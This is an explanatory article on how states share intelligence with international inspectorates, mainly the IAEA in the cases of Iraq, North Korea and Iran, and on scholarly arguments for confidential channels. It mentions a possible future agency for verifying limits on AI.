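# Passing National Intelligence Through International Organizations: the IAEA, Iran, and a Possible AI Agency

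## How national intelligence reaches an international inspectorate

Governments that suspect a rival of breaking an arms control agreement often pass intelligence to an international inspectorate, the body that checks whether states keep the agreement. The inspectorate can then investigate with its own staff and report under its own name. The government that supplied the lead stays in the background, as do its sources and methods (the people and techniques that produced the intelligence). The main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which has acted on national intelligence about Iraq, North Korea and Iran, among others. Diplomats have argued about the practice since 1991. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence because some proposals would create an international agency to verify limits on advanced AI development, though no such agency with inspection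 powers exists yet.

### Why spies and inspectors need each other

A spy agency can photograph a building from orbit, intercept a purchase order or recruit an engineer, but it cannot lawfully enter the building. Inspectors can enter, take samples and question the staff, though mostly at places the state has declared. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, calls these strengths complementary. Intelligence agencies are better at detecting the first signs of cheating, and inspectorates have the legitimacy to inspect in person. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise says that intelligence helps to identify the location and inspection lets someone "get under the roof".

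Legitimacy can get international inspectors into places that a national government's own staff could not enter. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, notes that IAEA staff took samples at North Korean plants that Americans would almost certainly never have been able to visit. But the inspectors could not search whole countries, so they needed someone to tell them which buildings to search. In 1991 the IAEA had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who then led it, said in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* that they could not go about "like heroin dogs sniffing through every kilometer of a country".

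### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA Secretariat, the professional staff under a Director General, carries out inspections and writes the reports. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides how to respond and can find a state in non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA cannot itself force a state to open a site, but the Security Council has legal power to compel states and can ultimately authorize force.

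Inspectors get their right of entry from an agreement with each state. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, member states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which are meant to verify that the material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration through measurements and inspections. In routine inspections, they may go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants.

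The standard safeguards agreement provides for a special inspection, which the IAEA may request when it considers the state's own information inadequate. According to David Fischer's 1997 history of the IAEA, the state has to consent. If it refuses, the Board can order it to admit the inspectors at once, and if it refuses again, the Board can go to the Security Council. Fischer observes that a state incriminates itself by refusing.

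In May 1997 the Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, which states may adopt on top of the first. A state that does so must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research and some manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. It must also admit inspectors to every building on a nuclear site, and to other places when the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency. A tip about an unfamiliar building is more useful when a protocol is in force, because inspectors can follow it up without the confrontation that a special inspection brings.

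### A handover, step by step

Officials of the supplying state bring documents or images to Vienna, or show them to a few senior people in a closed briefing. The IAEA treats the material as third-party information, meaning that it comes from neither the accused state nor the IAEA's own inspections. Under the Statute, each member should provide whatever information it judges helpful, so a state can withhold information about itself and its friends. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes governments degrading photographs before sharing them, which makes the images harder to authenticate.

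Next, the Secretariat's analysts try to corroborate the claim by comparing it with evidence they already hold that does not depend on the same source, such as inspection results, environmental samples, commercial satellite images and trade records. If the claim looks credible, the Secretariat questions the accused state and may ask to visit a site. The Director General reports the answers, or the lack of them, to the Board, which may vote on a resolution.

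A recent Iranian case shows how long this can take. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), Russian diplomats in Vienna who are critical of the outcome, describe it in *IAEA Verification Activities*. On 30 April 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that his secret services had stolen half a ton of Iranian nuclear documents. Israel shared them with the IAEA Secretariat. Five months later, at the UN General Assembly, Netanyahu complained that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question. Yukiya Amano, then IAEA Director General, replied that the agency took no information at face value.

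The IAEA did ask its questions, after evaluating all relevant information in 2018 and 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board two reports in the first half of 2020. He asked for access to two sites and did not mention the Israeli archive. Iran answered that papers based on the "fabricated information" of intelligence services did not oblige it to act. On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to open the sites, the first time in almost ten years that it had needed a vote to pass a safeguards resolution. Russia and China voted against, and seven states abstained.

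Five years later, on 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, Reuters). By then the case no longer depended on documents alone. According to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack*, the IAEA's report held that Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

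### Iraq and the argument of 1991

A generation earlier, an inspector could hardly have admitted to any of this. Leslie Thorne, a British veteran of the IAEA, told the Los Angeles Times that if he had hinted in mid-1990 at getting information from an intelligence agency, "my neck would have been wrung". Until 1991, Fischer writes, governments were also reluctant to give intelligence to any international organization, because they feared exposing their sources or revealing how much their satellites could see.

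Before the Gulf War, a single inspector went to Iraq twice a year for at most two days, accompanied by an Iraqi official even at dinner. He checked three reactors and a storage shed at Tuwaitha, a large research centre outside Baghdad. Elsewhere in the same compound, Iraqi scientists were secretly separating plutonium and working on uranium enrichment, but the inspector had no instructions to look there.

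After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered far more intrusive inspections and set up a Special Commission. Blix told the United Nations General Assembly in October 1991 that the Commission named sites to search based on information from member states. In *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (Onderco 2016), he recalled that one such lead came from American pictures showing unusual commotion at a bombed plant. Inspectors went there and were at first bewildered by the wreckage, but then recognized it as calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets. On 18 July 1991 the Board declared Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding since safeguards began in 1959.

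Blix concluded that inspectors could uncover secret work if they had intelligence about where to look, an unequivocal right to go there at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council. His account gave intelligence agencies slightly too much credit, since none had warned the IAEA about the Iraqi programme and Blix himself doubted that any had known much. The leads came only after a war and with the help of an Iraqi defector. Thorne thought the problem was more fundamental than missing information, because the old system was not designed to catch a country like Iraq.

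In October 1991 Blix told the US Senate that the IAEA could not engage in intelligence activities itself, but that he saw "no reason why a special unit" should not receive selected information from national satellites (Blix 1991, *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*). On 5 December he put the plan to the Board. Two specialists working directly under him would analyse what states sent in and advise him whether to use it. He conceded that governments might supply information for ulterior reasons and that relying on it unconditionally would be a mistake, but said that ignoring it would be a bigger one. He also said that an agency that worked only with what officials in Baghdad told it would be a "paper tiger".

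Western governments backed him, but the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, objected for reasons that Maslov and Ustinov summarize. Its members feared that the IAEA would become another Interpol, dependent on the files of national services, and that it would legitimize spying in its own name. They saw a threat to the sovereignty on which safeguards were based. They also thought it unfair to treat every country as a suspect because of Iraq, when the companies and states that had sold Iraq its equipment shared the blame. The Los Angeles Times reported that some members expected rich countries to use the new powers to hold back peaceful nuclear energy in poor ones.

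David Kay, an American who had led an IAEA team in Iraq, pointed out that intelligence tips are ambiguous and often wrong. He said that if he were North Korea, he would plant a false tip so that inspectors would rush in, find nothing, and have a harder time justifying the next search.

The Board settled the matter on 25 February 1992, after long consultations, by leaving out any mention of "intelligence" or "national means". It reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections, which it expected to be rare, and its "rights to obtain and to have access to additional information and locations". *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), which draws on the Board's records, shows how quickly members began to read the text differently. Germany and Belgium regretted the omission as soon as the Board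 had decided. The German representative insisted that the Director General could and should use "all information available to him regardless of its source". France read the compromise almost as broadly, while others spoke only of "additional information".

Blix went ahead anyway, and by May 1993 he was telling the Board that the Secretariat had taken steps to collect and analyse whatever relevant information states gave it. The Additional Protocol widened inspectors' access but did not specify how they should handle intelligence, and the Secretariat did not describe its procedures to member states until 2014. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) write in their safeguards textbook, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, that the Board has never endorsed or rejected the use of third-party information, which has become commonplace.

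### The first test: North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, about six weeks after the Board's compromise. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several. The United States, which suspected a much larger hidden stock, then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. They looked like stores for radioactive waste that someone had tried to disguise, and the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made.

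North Korea called the buildings military and refused access. Blix asked for a special inspection, and when North Korea refused that too, he took the dispute to the Board along with the American pictures. According to the 2010 history, the Board was "stunned to silence". It gave North Korea three months to comply. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council, which never managed to enforce the inspection.

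The case was a favourable test of the practice, though. The inspectors had laboratory evidence of a false declaration that did not depend on American intelligence, and the images showed them where to look for the rest. Few later cases were as straightforward, but intelligence has played a part in most of them. Maslov and Ustinov, who distrust the practice, and the Belfer Center paper, which defends it, both say that outside information contributed to nearly every finding of non-compliance. Romania in 1992 does not fit this pattern well, because its new government had itself asked for the inspection.

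### Three views of the practice

Critics call the practice laundering, meaning that a state passes its accusation through an international organization to hide its origin and make it look neutral. The term assumes that the accusation gets little real checking along the way. Unease about the practice extends beyond governments under suspicion. Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA’s use of Information* (2013) reproduces a 2013 interview in which Blix, who had originally asked for the intelligence, told Bloomberg that the IAEA "must not be the prolonged arm of intelligence agencies".

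Defenders of the practice see a useful confidential channel through which a state can expose a violation without revealing how it found out. Critics who call it laundering believe that powerful states use the inspectors' good reputation to support their own claims and erode it in the process. A middle group would accept intelligence only under strict rules for checking it and for telling the accused state what the evidence is.

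## The Iran file, from secret documents to the 2015 assessment

The most disputed handover of intelligence to the IAEA began with a set of electronic files about Iran. American intelligence obtained the files from an Iranian source in 2004, according to The Washington Times (2005). They described work between 2001 and 2003 to fit the Shahab-3, a missile with a range of about 620 miles, with a warhead the size and shape of a nuclear one. The newspaper also reported doubts about whether some of the documents were authentic.

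Journalists came to call the collection "the laptop", perhaps wrongly. Intelligence officials later told the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a research group in Washington, that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, that the authorities had found him out, and that his wife had smuggled the electronic media out of the country. The laptop may only have been the machine on which the Americans showed the files to others.

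In mid-July 2005, American intelligence officials met the IAEA's leaders in Vienna and showed them data from more than 1,000 pages of computer simulations and accounts of experiments, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald summarized. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. CALLS U.S. DATA ON IRAN’S NUCLEAR AIMS UNRELIABLE*, some IAEA officials said they were suspicious of the material, partly because most of the papers were in English rather than Persian.

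The IAEA called the material the "alleged studies" and sorted it into three subjects. The first was the Green Salt Project, a plan to convert uranium dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride, a green compound used to make either uranium metal or the gas that is enriched. The other two were tests of high explosives and the redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the payload back through the atmosphere.

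Inspectors had already established in 2003 and 2004 that Iran had hidden nuclear experiments for almost two decades, and Iran had admitted much of this. Those violations involved nuclear material, which the IAEA has a clear right to check, but the alleged studies were mostly about engineering. In a report to the Board, the IAEA (2006) acknowledged that without "some nexus to nuclear material" it had only limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work. It therefore asked Iran to cooperate "as a matter of transparency".

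Iran did not cooperate much. In December 2005 it replied that the questions concerned "baseless allegations". The following month it agreed to discuss green salt but not the other two subjects, and the Secretariat showed Iranian officials a process diagram and some correspondence. They answered in February 2006 that no such project had existed. They said it would have made no sense to develop the process at home when Iran had already bought the technology abroad. The IAEA noted, however, that the company named in the documents had worked for Iran's declared nuclear programme, on a uranium conversion plant and an ore-processing plant.

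### ElBaradei's caution

Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who led the IAEA until November 2009, tried to resolve questions about Iran's past nuclear activities by negotiating a list of them with Iran. In August 2007 the Secretariat and Iran agreed on a "work plan", and by February 2008 the IAEA had cleared six of its items, including the history of Iran's centrifuges. The alleged studies remained unresolved, along with a few related questions about military procurement.

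The IAEA needed permission from the government that had supplied the documents before it could discuss them with Iran. It had been describing the allegations to Iran since 2005 and had shown it papers on green salt in 2006. But ElBaradei (2008) told the Board on 3 March, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, that the IAEA had received authority to show the explosives documents only in early February and the missile documents only in mid-February. This was more than two and a half years after the briefing in the skyscraper. ElBaradei promised "due process" in examining whether the papers were authentic, and said the IAEA had not detected any use of nuclear material in connection with the studies.

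His head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen of Finland, had given a more alarming account a week earlier. Iran Watch's *IAEA Reports on New Centrifuge, Nuclear Weapon Evidence* reports that on 25 February he presented the evidence to diplomats from the member states in a closed briefing, using newly declassified documents, sketches and a video. According to a participant's notes described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*, he explained that the missile's payload would go off about 600 yards above its target, which made sense only for a nuclear warhead. He also told the diplomats that intelligence agencies in several countries had supplied corroborating evidence. Simon Smith, the British ambassador, stressed to reporters that the material came from multiple sources, according to RFE/RL. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the material a forgery.

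Iran then studied what the Secretariat was allowed to show it. According to Iran's own account, reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, it asked for copies but the United States refused, so Iranian experts had to take notes from a slide presentation, which they reviewed in three days. In May 2008 Iran submitted a 117-page reply. According to the IAEA, the reply confirmed some names of people, places and organizations but otherwise focused on flaws in form and format, and dismissed the documents as forged and the data as fabricated.

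Iran's complaint about access was well founded, because ElBaradei made it too. In his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* of 2 June 2008, he said the IAEA had received much of the information only in electronic form and "was unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran". He asked for the release of whatever would not help others build a weapon, including papers that seemed to connect the three subjects. He also criticized Iran for withholding documents, interviews and substantive explanations.

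ElBaradei then put the allegations "into perspective". The IAEA had no information that Iran had designed or made a weapon's nuclear components, apart from one 15-page document on shaping uranium metal into hemispheres. Iran had received the document from the smuggling network that sold it centrifuge designs, and said it had never asked for it. A few days earlier, at another closed briefing, Heinonen had called Iran's possession of a drawing of a warhead part "alarming", according to diplomats quoted in Fox News' *U.S. Says IAEA Report Increases Concerns Over Covert Nuke Program in Iran*. Both men were working from the same file, but Heinonen stressed what the documents implied if they were genuine, while ElBaradei stressed what inspectors had not found.

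After August 2008, Iran stopped engaging substantively with the subject. Other governments kept sending information, and the Secretariat wrote to Tehran about it in October 2010 after trying and failing to discuss it.

### Amano decides to publish

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei, and the IAEA's language became firmer almost at once. Under ElBaradei, the agency had written that the information "appears to be generally consistent". In February 2010 it called the material "broadly consistent and credible" in its technical detail, dates, people and organizations. The journalist Gareth Porter, who believes the documents are fakes, quotes both phrases as evidence that the IAEA's endorsement grew stronger after ElBaradei left.

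A US diplomatic cable from Vienna, published by WikiLeaks as *10UNVIEVIENNA75*, describes a 2010 IAEA briefing at which Iran's ambassador, Soltanieh, dismissed the evidence as coming from "the stupid American laptop". He also suggested that technical details were acceptable in a briefing but would obstruct cooperation if they appeared in the Director General's report. Herman Nackaerts, a senior safeguards official, disputed this. Unlike a briefing, which leaves only the notes of those present, a report to the Board becomes part of the official record and can support a resolution.

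In May 2011 Iran offered to take questions if the IAEA would first declare the 2007 work plan complete and return to routine inspections. Amano refused. In September he told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the IAEA's concerns in more detail soon, so that all members would be fully informed. IRNA, Iran's state news agency, claimed in *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (2011) that Russia, China and some European and non-aligned states had urged Amano to stay neutral, and that he had taken his orders from Washington.

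Amano issued the report, GOV/2011/65, on 8 November 2011 and sent it to the Security Council the same day, as a 2010 Council resolution required. His covering letter appears in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2011). The report was officially restricted until the Board released it ten days later, but it leaked almost immediately.

Personality explains only part of the difference between the two men. Amano had material that ElBaradei had lacked in June 2008, including documents that connected the uranium and missile projects. After three years of Iranian silence, it was also harder to argue that patience would bring answers. But Amano chose to put the case in writing when he could have continued ElBaradei's closed briefings.

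### The AMAD Plan in the 2011 annex

Most of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) is a routine account of centrifuges and uranium stocks. The case about weapons is in a 14-page annex, which reviews the history, assesses the sources and then covers 12 areas of suspected work, from management and purchasing to missile work.

The annex traces the programme to the Physics Research Centre, which Iran's defence establishment set up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. According to member states, its activities had been brought together under the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer, and an office apparently named after Orchid Street in Tehran ran its affairs. Most of the work seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003.

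Two of the plan's projects mattered most to the IAEA's argument. Project 5 was meant to provide uranium for a secret enrichment programme, and Project 111 was meant to fit a new spherical payload inside the Shahab-3. In May 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran any link between them. It later saw documents that connected them, and concluded that the uranium was intended for the warhead after being enriched and turned into metal.

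According to information from member states, senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" late in 2003 because they worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Staff stayed on to record what they had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. Member states also reported that some activities resumed later and that Fakhrizadeh kept the leading role through several reorganizations. Heinonen, who had left the IAEA by then, pointed out in *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran* (2011) that the IAEA had never before published details of how the programme was organized.

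### Who supplied the evidence

The core of the file was still the alleged studies documentation, which the IAEA attributes to one unnamed member state. It ran to "over a thousand pages" of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The Secretariat met with that state several times to ask about its forensic tests on the documents and about the underlying sources. Most of the details about the AMAD Plan came from this collection.

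The IAEA had also received information from "more than ten Member States", including purchasing and financial records, details of travel by people said to be involved, and health and safety documents. In the IAEA's view, this information "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the original collection and extends well beyond it. The annex does not identify the states or explain how many had sources of their own, so the figure does not mean that ten governments separately confirmed each allegation. Intelligence services share material with one another, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than something inspectors have found themselves.

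The Secretariat found the information "to be, overall, credible", mainly because it came from a wide variety of independent sources and was consistent in its technical content, the people and organizations involved, and its dates. "Overall" meant that the IAEA was vouching for the information as a whole, without certifying each document. It went further on the Project 111 papers, which it thought were unlikely to be forgeries because they were so extensive and complex.

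Support for the findings varied considerably. The annex cites only member states for work on a neutron source, the component that starts the chain reaction, and for preparations for a nuclear test. The evidence of test preparations included a Persian document on safety arrangements, which a second government said matched the practice of states that had tested nuclear weapons. The account of the halt order also came from member states.

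The IAEA did more of its own checking on the explosives. One government had told it that Iran, in a large experiment in 2003, used a system for setting off a hemispherical charge at many points at once. The IAEA independently confirmed that such a design existed and which country it came from, and states with nuclear weapons told it that some known weapons used the concept. It also traced a foreign expert who had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds. It confirmed his presence in three separate ways, including an interview with him. A member state told it that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. None of this proved that the 2003 experiment took place, but it showed that Iran had access to someone with the relevant knowledge.

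Member states said that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, for explosive tests that imitate the compression of a nuclear core. Commercial satellite images were consistent with this, and independent evidence, including one of the expert's publications, allowed the IAEA to confirm when the chamber was built and some of its dimensions. The IAEA could only infer what Iran had done inside it.

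Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, after an earlier tip about explosive testing, and had found nothing. IRNA cited those visits as proof that the matter was closed and wrote that the supposed steel boxes had turned out to be metal toilets. But the visits could not settle the question, because the inspectors had chosen which areas to visit from satellite images, and none of these areas contained the building that later became suspect.

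The Secretariat examined the missile payload design with experts from states that had not supplied the information. They compared it with chemical, biological, conventional and other possible payloads and concluded that only a nuclear one fitted. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that the underlying information, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. This narrowed the argument over these papers to whether they were genuine, although IRNA later maintained that even if they were, the work could have been conventional.

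Some of the evidence came from Iran itself, which had acknowledged the Physics Research Centre, its contacts with the smuggling network and the document on uranium metal. Iran had also told the IAEA that it developed fast-acting detonators, of a type useful in nuclear weapons, for civilian and conventional military purposes. The IAEA accepted that such uses existed, "albeit few", but complained that Iran had never explained its own need for the detonators.

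The annex was weakest on the years after 2003, and the IAEA acknowledged that it had less information about them. It wrote that some activities "may still be ongoing". Slavin (2011), reporting for the news agency IPS, noticed that this statement rested on very few sources. The claim of work on a neutron source after 2004 came from one unnamed state, and the claim that Iran had modelled a nuclear device on computers in 2008 and 2009 came from two. Heinonen nevertheless read the report as concluding that military nuclear work "probably" continued, which is stronger than the IAEA's "may".

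IRNA replied that the annex contained nothing new and that all of it came from the laptop. This was wrong about the interviews, the satellite images and the information from other governments, but closer to the truth about the AMAD Plan. IRNA also objected that neither Iran nor the IAEA had ever seen an original document and that nothing in the file showed Iran using nuclear material. ElBaradei had raised similar points three years earlier.

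### Four more years of questions

After the report, Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 about how to structure an investigation, but reached no agreement. In November 2013 they signed a Framework for Cooperation and started again with smaller steps. Iran carried out all 15 agreed measures on its declared nuclear programme. Only three other measures concerned possible military dimensions (PMD), the IAEA's label for activities that might be connected with a weapon, and Iran had completed one of them by July 2015.

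The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers on 14 July 2015 sped up the investigation. On the same day, Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, signed a "Road-map" that set deadlines. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, the IAEA would send its questions by 15 September, and experts would finish their meetings and visits by 15 October. Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. The Road-map allowed five months for the entire investigation, whereas the talks of 2012 and 2013 had lasted about 16 months without producing even a procedure.

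Iran met the deadlines but conceded little. It denied ever having a coordinated weapons programme, and specifically that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had existed as parts of one, but it confirmed a significant proportion of the IAEA's information about the organizations involved. It said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that these did not match the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

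The IAEA got into Parchin too late to learn much. Satellite images showed that after it first asked for access in February 2012, workers at the suspect location covered the main building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the surrounding ground. When Amano visited on 20 September 2015, he saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber.

Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but environmental samples contained no trace of explosive compounds or their ingredients. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to indicate a connection with nuclear material. When Iran provided an aerial photograph to contest the satellite evidence, the IAEA obtained new images from different sources, which supported the presence of a large cylinder in the summer of 2000. The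 agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation and that Iran's building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

### The final assessment

Amano sent his report, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), to the Board on 2 December. Its main conclusion was that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as "a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003. Some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort. The work did not "advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications that such activities took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

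The central allegation of 2011, an organized programme that ended in 2003, therefore survived. The suggestion that work might still be going on did not. Several of the individual findings also changed:

| Subject | Annex, November 2011 | Final assessment, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium supply | A project to obtain uranium for secret enrichment; kilograms of uranium metal available but not used | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had later declared; a "technically flawed" process for making uranium salts |
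| Designs from the smuggling network | Concern that Iran had received more advanced designs than Libya | No activity directly traceable to the network's designs |
| Detonators | Few uses outside nuclear weapons | Relevant to a nuclear weapon, but with growing civilian and conventional use |
| Computer modelling | Reports from two states of studies in 2008 and 2009 | Modelling of a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though incomplete and fragmented |
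| Neutron source | Reports from member states, including possible work after 2004 | One indicator weaker than the IAEA had thought; no overall finding |
| Missile workshops | Iran's refusal to allow visits | Visits to two workshops, which matched the documents |
| Test preparations; arming and firing system | Documents and reports from member states | No new information |

The workshop visits gave the IAEA a rare chance to compare the disputed documents with real places. They confirmed that the workshops existed and had the features described, but not that anyone had made warhead parts in them. The modelling finding is notable because the annex had relied on few sources for the later studies. Member states had since provided more information, and the IAEA had noticed matching passages and similar figures in papers that Iranian researchers had published openly. Iran attributed those papers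 to one person's doctoral work and denied that anyone in the country had ever modelled a nuclear device.

The IAEA had also revised a suspicion from its own measurements. In August 2011, inspectors at an Iranian laboratory had measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. After re-evaluating the records in 2014, the IAEA decided that the discrepancy fell within the normal uncertainty of nuclear accounting.

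### Why the Board closed the item

On 15 December 2015 the Board held a special meeting on the assessment and adopted a resolution on it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The resolution ended the Board's consideration of the PMD question, even though Iran had not accepted the main finding and Parchin remained unexplained.

The Road-map agreed in July made this possible. It required Iran to provide explanations, attend meetings and allow certain visits, all "aimed at" resolving the outstanding issues. It did not require Iran to confess or to satisfy the IAEA on every point. Amano could therefore report that Iran had completed all the activities on schedule and that some of its answers did not stand up to scrutiny. The Road-map also specified that he would deliver the assessment "for action by the Board", so a decision was due as soon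 as he delivered it.

The political reason was the nuclear deal, which offered Iran relief from sanctions in return for strict limits on its nuclear programme. In the text, the six powers had agreed to submit a resolution to the Board aimed at closing the issue. Demanding a full admission about work that had mostly ended 12 years earlier could have jeopardised those limits. Salehi had anticipated this in July. In an interview quoted in The Algemeiner's *Iran Says Side Agreement Reached With IAEA Over Possible Military Dimensions* (2015), he called the understanding with the IAEA "political" and said that the deal would go ahead regardless of what the IAEA reported.

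Amano defended the assessment to the Board as "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. The Board's decision did not withdraw any of his findings or clear Iran of the original suspicion. The IAEA could still ask about undeclared nuclear material if new evidence appeared, as it did after Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

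## The case for a confidential channel

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement can publish what it knows or keep quiet. Supporters of giving intelligence to inspectorates argue that both choices are often bad, and that it is better to share the intelligence with an inspectorate that can keep it secret. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson make the fullest version of this argument in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), applying it to nuclear weapons, war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment.

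They call the problem a "disclosure dilemma". A state faces it when it would gain from revealing a violation but would suffer if the details became widely known. The gain, called the incrimination benefit, might be sanctions on the rival, a vote against it at the IAEA's Board, or enough pressure to make it stop. The harm, called the adaptation cost, comes when others learn what the state knows, work out how it knows, and change their behaviour. A target who learns of a wiretap changes phones, and a government that discovers an informer may imprison or kill him. Published photographs of a hidden nuclear site can prompt other governments with something to hide to build underground.

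During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that gave Serbian leaders this kind of warning. Carnegie and Carson quote David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, as saying that the Serbs went back to the killing fields, destroyed the mass graves and scattered the evidence.

A state may still decide that the benefits of going public outweigh the harm. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles. The pictures won President Kennedy support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But the CIA complained in a memorandum the following March that, after so many revelations, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

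Other disclosures do very little harm, because the rival cannot adapt or already knows about the source. Israel's announcement in 2018 that it had stolen Iran's nuclear archive was probably one of these, since Iran would almost certainly have noticed that half a ton of documents was missing.

### Why a bare accusation is not enough

Carnegie and Carson think governments usually can't solve this problem by "scrubbing", which is what intelligence officers call publishing a conclusion without saying how the state reached it. The details a government removes are often the ones others need to check the claim or act on it. For example, if a government tells peacekeepers only that one side has broken a ceasefire, they have nothing to investigate.

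Scrubbing also makes the accuser harder to believe. A government that accuses a rival almost always has a stake in the outcome, and other governments know this. Without details, they cannot tell whether the accusation is honest or merely convenient. Carnegie and Carson quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks recipients with no knowledge of the source may reasonably "suspect that they are being manipulated".

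The state could instead show the raw intelligence to its closest allies, but they are rarely the governments it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson imagine American leaders who want the IAEA's Board to act against a suspected proliferator. These leaders might trust only a few members, such as Britain and Australia, with the raw intelligence, but need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia. Carnegie and Carson conclude that states mostly keep sensitive intelligence to themselves because each of these alternatives is weak.

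### How an organization can help

Scholars have often described international organizations as conveyor belts that carry information from each member to all the others. Sharing intelligence this way makes the problem worse, because every additional reader might adapt. Carnegie and Carson prefer to compare the organization to a bank vault. It needs a confidentiality system, meaning rules and facilities for receiving sensitive information and limiting who sees it, and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement.

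A safe may be enough to protect anything left behind after a closed briefing for a few senior officials. An organization that receives a lot of material needs more, including classification levels, lists of cleared staff and penalties for leaks. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organization had built a separate, secure computer system for sensitive technical details.

The organization's experts then check the claim. An inspectorate can do this better than an organization that only reads submissions, because a tip can direct an inspection, and the inspection can produce evidence that the organization is free to share. Acton therefore calls the strengths of spies and inspectors complementary. Inspectors can also disprove an allegation, which gives a falsely accused state a reason to let them in. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence is controversial and creates risks for both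 intelligence agencies and inspectorates, although arms control agreements generally permit it. He still considers it critical to verification and wants it to become more common.

Finally, the organization publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. It may write a full version for a few of its staff and a redacted one for everyone else. The IAEA's 2011 report on Iran, for example, refers to "Member States" without naming them. Ideally, the inspectors find enough on their own that nobody else needs to see the original intelligence.

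Other governments should find the organization's conclusions more believable than the accuser's, because the organization does not share the accuser's narrow interests. Carnegie and Carson add that the organization must protect this credibility by confirming information through several sources and rejecting any that proves faulty. If it endorsed every tip, its endorsement would give other governments no more reason to believe a claim than they had when the accuser made it.

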